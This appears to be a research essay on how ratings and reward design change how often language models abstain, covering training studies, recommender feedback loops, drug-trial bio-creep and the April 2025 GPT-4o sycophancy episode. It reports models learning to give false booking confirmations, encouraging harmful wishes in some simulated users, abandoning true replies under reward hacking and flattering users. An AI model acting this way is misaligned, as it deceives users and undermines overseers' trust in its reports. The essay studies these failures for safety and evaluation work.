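The model had safety training and initially behaved well in most of these situations, but it learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, did too.

The booking task is the closest to abstention. "The booking failed" and "I don't know" are both honest replies that disappoint the user, and in both cases a false reply can please a user who can't check it. The simulated users couldn't see the tool's error, so they rated a false confirmation well and an honest report badly, and the model learned to stop admitting the failure. This fits the implied-threshold model, in which a very low detection rate removes any reason to abstain. But the model in this task had a clear error from the tool, whereas a model that abstains is uncertain. A hesitant "I don't know"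 might be easier or harder to suppress through training than a report of a known failure, and this experiment doesn't show which.

In the therapy situation, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful support. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If abstention worked the same way, a model might guess mainly for users who reward guesses, and its overall abstention rate would hardly change.

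Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Adding standard safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from claiming false successes, but the trained model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to reveal the damage. The added safety examples improved some test scores without making the model behave much better in the therapy situation.

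These results depend on simulated ratings in situations the researchers chose because they expected trouble. Companies have trained models on real reactions, but their reports focus on other outcomes. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that training on heart reactions most visibly made the model's tone more cheerful, and that pushing the reward too far produced endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The team tried removing examples that taught the reward model to score valid refusals lower, but this reduced the bias only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counter it. That reward protects safety refusals, but an honest "I don't know" to a harmless question had no such protection unless the helpfulness reward happened to favor it.

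Another team at Meta was more cautious about user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The team tried to predict several user reactions and used two of them, a thumbs up and whether the user would continue the conversation, to select training examples. They found reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, and consider their use in reinforcement learning an open question. One of the two standing questions for annotators was whether a reply was a false refusal. Asking this consistently without also asking whether the model should have admitted ignorance could push a model towards answering, though that may do little harm in a chat with a fictional character.

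Even a measured fall in abstention would not show that feedback caused it. *Learning from AVA* reports that the assistant abstained on 40–70% of queries when it could draw on only 50 reports, and on fewer than 10% after its developers expanded the collection to more than 4,000. From the two rates alone, someone might suspect that complaints about "I don't know" had made the system abstain less. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison with a version that has the same documents but hasn't learned from the feedback.

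### Rewards for correct answers

Developers commonly improve a model's reasoning by training it on problems whose answers a program can check. A right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, which implies a threshold of zero. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this training affects abstention in four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on problems they had made unsolvable by removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction, and on other unanswerable questions.

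Abstention fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Shi and colleagues call this drop the "hallucination tax". On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. The models typically invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the point for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows how often each model abstained on the unanswerable word problems after training.

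| Model | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

The first three models ended up far more cautious than they were before any of this training. Replacing 1% of the problems had little effect, and the smallest model needed 30%. A simple calculation suggests why the share matters. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is unanswerable, and a share *u* of them are. "I don't know" then earns *u* on average, while an answer earns (1 − *u*)*p*, where *p* is the chance of being right if the problem has an answer. Answering earns more only when *p* is above *u*/(1 − *u*), which is about 1% when 1% of the problems are unanswerable, 11% when 10% are, and 43% when 30% are. These figures are rough because models can partly tell the problems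 apart, but they show that a tiny share of unanswerable problems gives a model almost no incentive to abstain.

Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, though by up to 10 on a small set of competition problems. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical. On unanswerable factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 99% of the time after the mixed training, and a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored even higher. Shi and colleagues treat this result as evidence that the models learned the limits of their knowledge. Testing that claim would also require factual questions the models can answer.

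In a larger study of 20 models, Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar decline after training for reasoning. They could compare two of the reasoning models with the ordinary versions they came from. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should, and they were worse even on mathematics and science, which their training had emphasized. But both had learned mainly by imitating reasoning that other models had written, so a correctness reward had affected them only indirectly. The decline in the third stage of Tülu 3 is better evidence about the reward's effect.

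When the researchers let one of the reasoning models write up to 4,096 tokens before answering instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or fell. Doubt often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognize a problem as unsolvable and still fail to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that described when to abstain restored some abstention without causing many needless abstentions, so the models had kept at least some of the ability to tell when they should abstain.

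*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) showed this more directly on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. When the conclusion did not follow, the false reply "it follows" always earned a fixed reward, because the reward didn't require a proof. The true reply earned a reward only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow. When the false reply earned clearly more reward on average, training almost eliminated the true one. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. In the ten models that had stopped giving the true reply, the classifier was given one puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, and it still ranked the first higher at least 92% of the time, so the models still represented the difference even though they no longer reported it.

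A wrong answer that users don't notice has the same advantage as the false reply in this experiment, because it gets rewarded without a check. Even so, a model whose true replies improved fast enough kept giving them, even when the false reply had brought slightly more reward at the start. As a control, the researchers rewarded other models' true replies at random, at the initial success rate, so that improving brought no extra reward. All nine of those models stopped giving the true reply. For an assistant that learns from ratings, this suggests that rewarding well-founded honest replies matters most early in training, while the model still gives them often enough to improve.

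Training with correctness rewards can also improve abstention if the rewards give credit for it. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for identifying what was missing. The model improved at both and still did well on answerable questions. The reinforcement stage used Shi and colleagues' unanswerable problems and, according to *Abstain-R1*, took only about 20 hours of processor time per 100 steps.

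### Training that causes too much abstention

Some training makes a model abstain far too often, as Reinforced Hesitation did with a penalty of 20. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school mathematics with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model started out 70% accurate when it answered, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of about 2.3 (0.7/0.3). With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, probably because training raised its accuracy above the 75% needed to break even. With a penalty of about 9, it answered at most 3% of the problems in both runs. Answering at that penalty is worthwhile only when the model is more than about 90% likely to be right, but a model that could identify its most reliable answers would presumably still answer more than 3% of the problems.

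*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a sensible penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain even on questions it usually gets right. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on half of its questions and 20% accurate on the rest. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and abstaining earns 0. Answering an easy question then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. But if training mostly changes the model's general readiness to answer, the hard questions push it toward abstaining more than seven times as strongly as the easy ones push it toward answering, and it stops answering both.

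In one experiment, training on a mix of easy and hard factual questions showed that the hard questions caused a model with 1.5 billion parameters to stop answering the easy ones. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers made the model answer those questions anyway, it still got 94–97% right. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median probability of answering stayed at 100%.

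Developers often rely on a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but this safeguard failed here. The penalty's pull back towards answering and the reward's pull both contain the factor *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the abstention rate, so both fade as abstention approaches 100%. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer who watches only that curve sees steady improvement.

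Training may also apply a different penalty from the one written into the reward, so the reward values alone are not enough to predict what a model will learn. A common method compares several replies to the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If only one reply is an answer and the rest abstain, this division cancels the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that a penalty of 4.5, which should imply a threshold of 82%, then acts like a penalty of 1, with a threshold of 50%.

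A collapse into abstention need not be permanent. In a single run, a larger model was abstaining almost every time within 10 steps and continued to do so for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again. The recovery was uneven: the median probability of answering was 100%, but the average was 65%.

Che and colleagues avoid the problem by removing abstention from training. The model must always answer, and it learns to report its confidence under a scoring rule that makes honest reports the best strategy. After deployment, an external rule withholds low-confidence answers. In the small model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These results favor keeping the threshold outside the model, though the researchers read confidence from the model's internal activity and did not test confidence stated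 in words.

Other teams adjust the reward for abstaining during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for information, identifies another reason for excessive abstention: refusing takes much less work than a search with many steps. Its method gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong, and adjusts that reward when the model abstains too much or too little. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes the usual scores of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer because they fix the threshold for answering at 50%. It proposes an abstention reward that falls from 1 to −1 as the model's success rate on a question rises. This gives the model a stronger incentive to answer very easy questions and abstain on very hard ones, but answering still becomes the better choice at a success rate of 50%, so a developer who wants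 a threshold of 75% would need a different reward.

A model collapses towards abstention only if answering every question earns less reward than abstaining. Che and colleagues chose their mix of questions to meet this condition, and tested only short factual questions on which the model's first word decided whether it would answer. Ratings of chatbots usually favor answers over abstentions, so they should rarely produce this collapse. It is more likely in products where users quickly notice and punish mistakes, as with Cursor's Composer, which asked too many clarifying questions.

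### The untested link

Ratings directly support the first of the hypothesis's four claims, since people in Nahar and colleagues' study preferred wrong answers to "I don't know", at least when the answers didn't matter to them. The second claim, that training on such ratings lowers abstention, is an inference from those ratings and from experiments in which models learned to avoid an unrewarded "I don't know" or an unpopular admission of failure. Preference training mostly increased abstention in Tülu 3, which is a reason to doubt the second claim. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on real or simulated user ratings and compared its abstention with that of a control.

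The training experiments provide even less evidence that abstention falls in small steps. When researchers followed a behavior during training, it often changed quickly, within ten steps for Che and colleagues and a few rounds for Williams and colleagues. Reviewers might notice changes of that size if they tested for them. Williams and colleagues showed that standard tests can miss harmful changes, which makes the fourth claim more plausible, but those tests measured flattery and toxic language, not abstention.

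A developer could test the second claim by training two copies of an assistant on the same conversations and user ratings. One copy would learn from the ratings as they are. For the other, the developer would set the score of each "I don't know" to the average score of the answers to the same question, so that the ratings gave no direct reason to abstain more or less. After each round of training, both copies would answer the same set of questions with known answers. If the first copy abstained less than the second, and its additional answers were right less often than the original threshold required, the ratings would have lowered its threshold. The results across rounds would also show whether the threshold falls gradually or all at once.

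## What recommender systems show about feedback loops

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts each person sees, have learned from user reactions for much longer than chatbots have. They therefore provide evidence about many rounds of feedback, and the experiments on language models mostly lack such evidence.

A recommender picks a few items from a large collection, users click on or ignore them, and those reactions become training data for the next version. The data don't show how users would have reacted to the items the system left out. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) calls this problem algorithmic confounding, because a click reflects both what the user likes and what the system chose to show. For example, someone may watch three cooking videos because they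 love cooking or because the page offered little else.

### When a loop runs away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) shows when a recommender's feedback loop drives a user's interests to an extreme. In its model, *μ* is the user's interest in an item, which can change each time the item is shown. The loop is weakly degenerate if the distance between *μ* and its starting value eventually exceeds any given bound, even if *μ* later returns. It is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually exceeds any given bound and stays above it.

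For an item that the system keeps showing, weak degeneracy occurs if interest above some level always has a chance of rising further and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further. This condition is so mild that even an interest that usually returns to normal can meet it, because a long enough run of chance increases will eventually carry the interest past any bound. Strong degeneracy, which is more worrying, follows if single changes are also limited in size and if, on average, interest rises by at least some fixed amount when it is very high and falls by at least some fixed amount when it is very low.

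A simpler version of the model, without chance, shows the difference between feedback that amplifies a deviation and feedback that corrects it. Interest changes according to

*μ*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)*μ*ₜ + *b*.

If *k* is not zero, interest has a resting point at −*b*/*k*, and each step multiplies the distance from it by 1 + *k*. After ten steps, that distance is 2.6 times as large if *k* = 0.1, but only about a third as large if *k* = −0.1. Interest settles there whenever *k* is between −2 and 0.

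An abstention rate can't grow without limit, but Jiang and colleagues note that their results also apply to bounded quantities after a suitable rescaling, such as converting the rate to log-odds. A degenerate loop would then push abstention towards 0% or 100%. If an assistant that answers more often makes errors that users notice and punish, *k* is negative and the rate settles. But if each round of training also makes errors harder to notice, as RLHF did in the experiments with persuasive wrong answers, this correction weakens and *k* could become positive.

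Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 time steps. Each item had its own random number between −0.01 and 0.01. Clicking the item added that number to the user's interest in it, and ignoring the item subtracted it. Clicks and interest therefore reinforced each other when the number was positive, while a negative number tended to pull interest back towards zero.

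Both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items under every selection method except random choice. A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly drove those interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks, so better predictions made the problem worse. Adding a little randomness to the perfect recommender also sped up this drift, because it helped the system find the items whose appeal grew fastest, but adding more slowed it.

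The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that the system didn't have to keep showing the same ones. New items have no obvious counterpart in abstention, where the system always chooses between answering and declining. The simulation also assumed that clicks reinforce interest, so it can't show how often this happens with real users.

### Retraining on the system's own data

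A feedback loop can do harm even if users' tastes never change. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users who each had a fixed benefit from every item and knew, on average, 98% of that benefit before choosing. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item they had not picked before. Users favored items near the top of the list, giving first place about six times the weight of tenth place. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on each user's true benefits.

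The similarity of two users' choices was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. If two users had each chosen 50 items and 10 were the same, their similarity was 10/90, or 11%. When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference soon faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step for 90 steps, the difference kept growing for all of them except the random one, with no matching gain in benefit. The users whose choices became most alike generally benefited least.

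So one round of training can look harmless in a test even when repeated rounds are not. Chaney and colleagues also warn that data collected under one recommender favor similar recommenders in later tests. Likewise, if a developer judges a new assistant by ratings of the current one's replies, those ratings could favor an assistant that behaves like the current one. If the current assistant's abstention rate has fallen from 30% to 5%, a sample of 10,000 rated replies contains about 500 abstentions instead of 3,000, assuming that users rate both kinds of reply equally often. A reward model trained on this sample has less evidence about when users accept "I don't know", and the developer may need that evidence to correct the decline.

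Weighting the ratings can partly compensate for feedback loops. If the assistant abstains on a certain type of question 5% of the time, each rating of such an abstention can count 20 times. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, weighting increased users' benefit and made their choices less alike. But it can't supply ratings for replies the system never gives or correct for errors that users miss.

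Later simulations have had more mixed results. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues used Amazon purchase data and found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated overall demand on a few popular products. Only some recommenders made users more alike over time. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that such studies are hard to generalize from or replicate because their designs vary so much and their methods are often unclear. These studies are better evidence that a loop can cause harm than of how often it does.

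### Clicks and considered judgment

Field evidence shows that what people react to can differ from what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted reactions such as replies and retweets. The users then rated both sets of tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the recent tweets, in standard deviations.

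| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. A company deciding by time spent would therefore have favored releasing it, as would a company relying on a survey that asked only about tweets in general. Similarly, an assistant's average rating could rise while its answers to drug questions got worse.

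When Milli and colleagues asked users what they wanted and picked the ten tweets each had rated highest, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking may help even less with abstention, because users can judge an answer fairly only after learning whether it was right. The participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were giving considered ratings when they preferred wrong answers to "I'm unable to answer that question".

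Milli and colleagues compared the two sets of tweets at a single point in time, so their results show a gap between reactions and preferences but not whether retraining widens it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing a loop. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative, though it had no detectable effect on partisanship. The researchers also found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so it had changed the list of accounts that even a chronological feed draws from.

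### Google's threshold for showing an ad

Most recommenders always fill the page, so they have no equivalent of abstaining. Search advertising is an exception because a search engine can leave ads off the page entirely. According to *Appendix Q* of the UK competition authority's study of Google's and Facebook's market power, Google weights each advertiser's bid by the ad's quality and shows the ad only if the result exceeds a minimum, called the Ad Rank Threshold. Lowering this threshold puts more ads on the page, including less relevant ones.

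In a short test, showing more ads can bring in more clicks and more money. But people who see many poor ads learn from them and become less likely to click on any ad, an effect Google's researchers call ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they measured it. Running an A/B test for longer did not work, because seasonal changes and other product updates altered the immediate effect of the ads by more than the slow change they were looking for.

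Their solution was to end the test by treating both groups identically. The procedure had three stages.

1. **Before the test.** Both groups see ads under the old setting, which checks that they behave alike.
2. **During the test.** One group gets the new setting, usually for about three months, while the other keeps the old one.
3. **After the test.** Both groups again see ads under the same setting. Any difference in how often they click must now come from what they learned during the test.

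This design gives no result until the end. To follow the learning as it happened, the Google researchers added another group that also got the new setting but had different members each day, drawn from people who had almost always seen the old setting. On any day, the permanent and daily groups saw ads under the same setting and differed only in their past experience.

Suppose the old setting gets 100 clicks per 1,000 searches and the new one gets 120 on the first day, which suggests a gain of 20%. After three months, the daily group, which is new to the setting, still clicks 120 times, but the permanent group clicks only 95 times. The permanent group therefore clicks about 21% less than the daily group and 5% less than users of the old setting.

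In ten experiments, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves, all with the same learning rate. If half of the change on such a curve took 30 days, a one-week test would capture only 15% of it and a 90-day test would capture 88%. With more users, the one-week test would measure that 15% more precisely but would still miss the rest.

Three-month studies are too slow for everyday decisions, so Google also built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures available immediately. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this effect depended mainly on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. In 2011 Google changed its ranking formula to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two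 years, which the paper says was good for both users and the business.

The later evidence is less clear. The share of UK searches that showed any ads fell from at least 40% in 2010 to between 20% and 30% in 2019, according to *Appendix Q*, though a change in what people searched for could also explain this. But Google began showing a third ad at the top of some mobile results in August 2015 and a fourth for some searches in February 2016. The competition authority found that Google considered ads blindness when setting the number of ads, but found no evidence that it considered whether users would switch to a rival. Google's long-term experiments measured clicks on ads, so Google could use them to protect its future revenue without protecting everything users cared about.

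### Other tests of showing less

Other companies have also found that short tests can mislead. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested. In *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook's data scientists describe sending some users only a few notifications for a year. These users' activity fell at first but slowly recovered, and by the end they were using Facebook more.

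But long-term effects are sometimes small. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension. For some users, the extension hid 82% of the ads, which increased their active time by only 6% over six weeks. The effect on overall engagement was still small after 19 weeks. For others, it replaced the ads with the same number meant for other people, and in the long run their active time fell by 13%. As at Google, ad quality seems to have mattered, and here it mattered more than the number of ads.

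Facebook's own system did not change the number of ads it supplied to people whose ads were hidden. When ads were replaced, it supplied slightly less targeted ones. So part of the expected feedback loop was missing, at least over this period.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined a much longer experiment, in which Facebook had shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. In 2022, surveyed users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who did not. Yet both groups typically wanted about the same payment to give up Facebook for a month, $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without. Usage data can therefore be a poor measure of how much people value a product, even after nine years.

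### What carries over to abstention

Both kinds of system have missing outcomes, but an assistant's developer can recover more of them. Meta (2022) explains that Instagram can either send a notification or drop it, and can never observe how the same person would have reacted to the other choice. Its engineers therefore sent or dropped notifications at random to estimate the average difference in reactions. An assistant's developer also can't observe how the patient would have reacted to an answer about her antibiotic instead of "I don't know". But experts can grade the withheld answer, because its correctness doesn't depend on her reaction, whereas nobody can look up whether she would have enjoyed a video she wasn't shown.

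The correction that helped Google may be weaker for an assistant. People can usually tell that an ad was useless soon after clicking on it, so bad ads eventually lead them to click on fewer ads. Users could similarly learn to ignore an assistant's answers if it guesses too often, and a long experiment might detect this. But if they notice only 30% of its errors, they may keep trusting it, and usage could stay high however long the experiment runs.

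Users can also get used to a system that always answers. The X experiment suggests that using one algorithm for a while can change people's later choices, and people who rarely see "I don't know" might come to rate it lower when they do. That would lower the implied threshold. Restoring the old model would then not restore the old feedback, and new training would push abstention down more than before. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a developer could use the Google design to do so. Two groups would spend several months with assistants that abstain at different rates, then switch to the same assistant, and the developer would compare how they rate its abstentions.

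## Whether small acceptable changes add up across releases

Developers usually judge a new version of a system by comparing it with the version it replaces. They can therefore miss a large drop in how often the system says "I don't know" if the drop is spread over enough releases.

### Ten releases, two points each

Suppose a developer tests each new version on 1,000 questions and releases it if the abstention rate is no more than two percentage points below the previous version's. The original version abstains on 40% of the questions, and each later version abstains on exactly two percentage points fewer. The table shows each drop in the abstention rate in percentage points and in standard errors, which measure how much two samples of this size typically differ by chance.

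| Release | Abstention | Fall since the last release | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 2 points (0.9 standard errors) | 2 points (0.9) |
| 2 | 36% | 2 points (0.9) | 4 points (1.8) |
| 5 | 30% | 2 points (1.0) | 10 points (4.7) |
| 10 | 20% | 2 points (1.1) | 20 points (10.0) |

All ten versions pass. The first fall in the abstention rate could easily be noise, because two equally cautious versions tested on separate samples of 1,000 questions would differ by two percentage points or more over a third of the time. But by the tenth release, the system abstains half as often as it did at the start, and chance can't explain that difference of ten standard errors.

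The added errors can be just as hard to see. Say the original version gives 600 answers and 60 are wrong, a selective risk of 10%. Each release adds 20 answers, and half of those are wrong. Selective risk rises to 11.3% after the first release, too small a change to notice in a test of this size. After the tenth, it is 20%.

A larger test would help only partly. With about 9,300 questions per version, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point fall from 40% as statistically significant. But the rule allows a two-point fall from one version to the next, so every version would still pass even if the measurement were perfect. If the developer compared each version with the original instead, the second release would already fail.

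Ten two-point falls in abstention add up to 20 points only because they all go the same way. If each release were equally likely to raise or lower abstention by two points, the typical change after ten releases would be about six points (2 × √10). Small changes are therefore most dangerous when something keeps moving abstention in the same direction, as user feedback might. Ten releases could take only about two days at the fastest pace Cursor reports for Composer, which is a new version every five hours.

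### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical researchers have studied the same problem. When an effective drug already exists for a serious disease, giving some patients a placebo is usually unethical, so a trial compares the new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug can win approval even if it is slightly less effective, as long as the difference stays within an agreed margin. If each new drug is a little worse than the last and then becomes the standard for the next trial, a useless drug could eventually win approval. Researchers call this bio-creep.

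*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated how often bio-creep happens. Each run began with a trial comparing an effective drug with a placebo, in which the placebo group had events such as deaths at 1.5 times the drug group's rate. Ten non-inferiority trials followed. A new drug passed if its trial showed, with the usual statistical confidence, that it kept at least half of the current standard's effect. The simulation counted a drug as ineffective if the event rate on placebo was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug.

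In principle, three drugs could be enough. If each kept exactly half of the previous drug's effect on the simulation's logarithmic scale, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05. This rarely happened in the simulation. The table shows how many of 1,000 runs approved at least one ineffective drug.

| Conditions | Runs with an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | at most 6.0% |
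| Drugs' effects vary randomly between trials | at most 13.3% |
| Drugs' effects decline steadily | at most 16.3% |
| The same, and new drugs tend to be slightly weaker than the current standard | 23% in one setting |
| Effects decline, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the standard's effect | up to 48% |

The 6.0% came from a pessimistic case in which most new drugs were much weaker than the first. When new drugs were on average as good as the first and each drug's effect stayed constant, at most 0.6% of runs went wrong.

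Several features of the simulated trials made bio-creep so rare in the first row. An approved drug became the new standard only if it appeared to work better than the old one. The simulation also estimated each drug's effect through the whole chain of trials back to the original placebo group, and the uncertainty grew with each trial, which made weak drugs harder to approve. The standard's effect therefore tended to fluctuate instead of steadily falling.

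The ten-release example has none of these protections. A new version replaces the old one even if it abstains less, and nobody calculates the total change since the original. A version trained from the current model's weights inherits that model's lower abstention rate, much as new drugs in the fourth row tended to be slightly weaker than the current standard. The simulation does not give a probability for AI releases, but they appear to lack the conditions that made bio-creep rare.

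The first row assumes constancy, meaning that a drug works equally well in each trial. Everson-Stewart and Emerson dropped this assumption by supposing that the drugs worked only in some patients, who made up 95% of the first trial but only 45% of the last. Larger trials then gave much less protection against approving ineffective drugs. With 500 events per trial, ineffective drugs were approved in up to 10.2% of runs, compared with at most 1.0% when constancy held.

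An assistant's abstention rate can mislead in a similar way if the developer measures it on live questions. If users start asking harder questions, a system with a constant threshold will abstain more. A falling threshold could cancel out that rise, keeping the abstention rate at 40% while the system gave answers it would once have withheld. Using a fixed set of questions avoids this problem, though those questions may stop resembling what users ask.

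Easy test questions can also hide a fall in abstention. If 800 of 1,000 questions are so easy that no version abstains on them, a fall of ten percentage points on the other 200 is only two points overall, so the new version passes. Drug trials have a similar problem. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

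Bio-creep may also be a practical problem. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concluded that the margins researchers choose do not prevent a loss of effect on average. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on placebo trials of the original standard drug, so that the comparison doesn't depend entirely on the latest drug.

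### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an AI release that passed its tests and still went wrong involved flattery rather than abstention. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

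The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

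Two changes that each pass testing alone can still cause a failure when combined. Suppose the main reward favors a frank reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and two proposed changes each favor the flattering reply by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.4, so training still favors it. Both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, so training starts to favor flattery. These numbers are invented, but the same could happen to "I don't know" if one change rewarded longer replies and another rewarded replies that users liked.

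OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behavior. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update because users had reacted positively.

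The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and changed its launch rules.

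The episode supports the fourth part of the hypothesis, that a harmful change can pass review. It does not support the third, that the change arrives in small steps, because the shift was obvious within days. The episode also suggests that a model that guessed more often might have been released even if OpenAI's hallucination tests had detected the change. At the time, OpenAI used those tests mainly to track progress and did not usually block a release because of them.

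People would probably also take longer to notice a model abstaining less often. They can recognize flattery while reading a reply, and many did, but the patient with the antibiotic can't tell that last month's version would have referred her to a pharmacist.

### Release records on AA-Omniscience

Public benchmarks offer some evidence on how abstention has changed between real releases. The most useful is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models answer without searching the web, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

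The benchmark's main measure is a net score. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and any other reply earns 0, so the implied threshold is 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not correct. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30 has a net score of 10 and a hallucination rate of 50%.

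The table tracks OpenAI's models on this first version of the test. For two of them, the net score and limits on accuracy are enough to work out a range. For example, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page in September 2026. It was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which got 65% right, so it got at most 65% right and at most 21% wrong.

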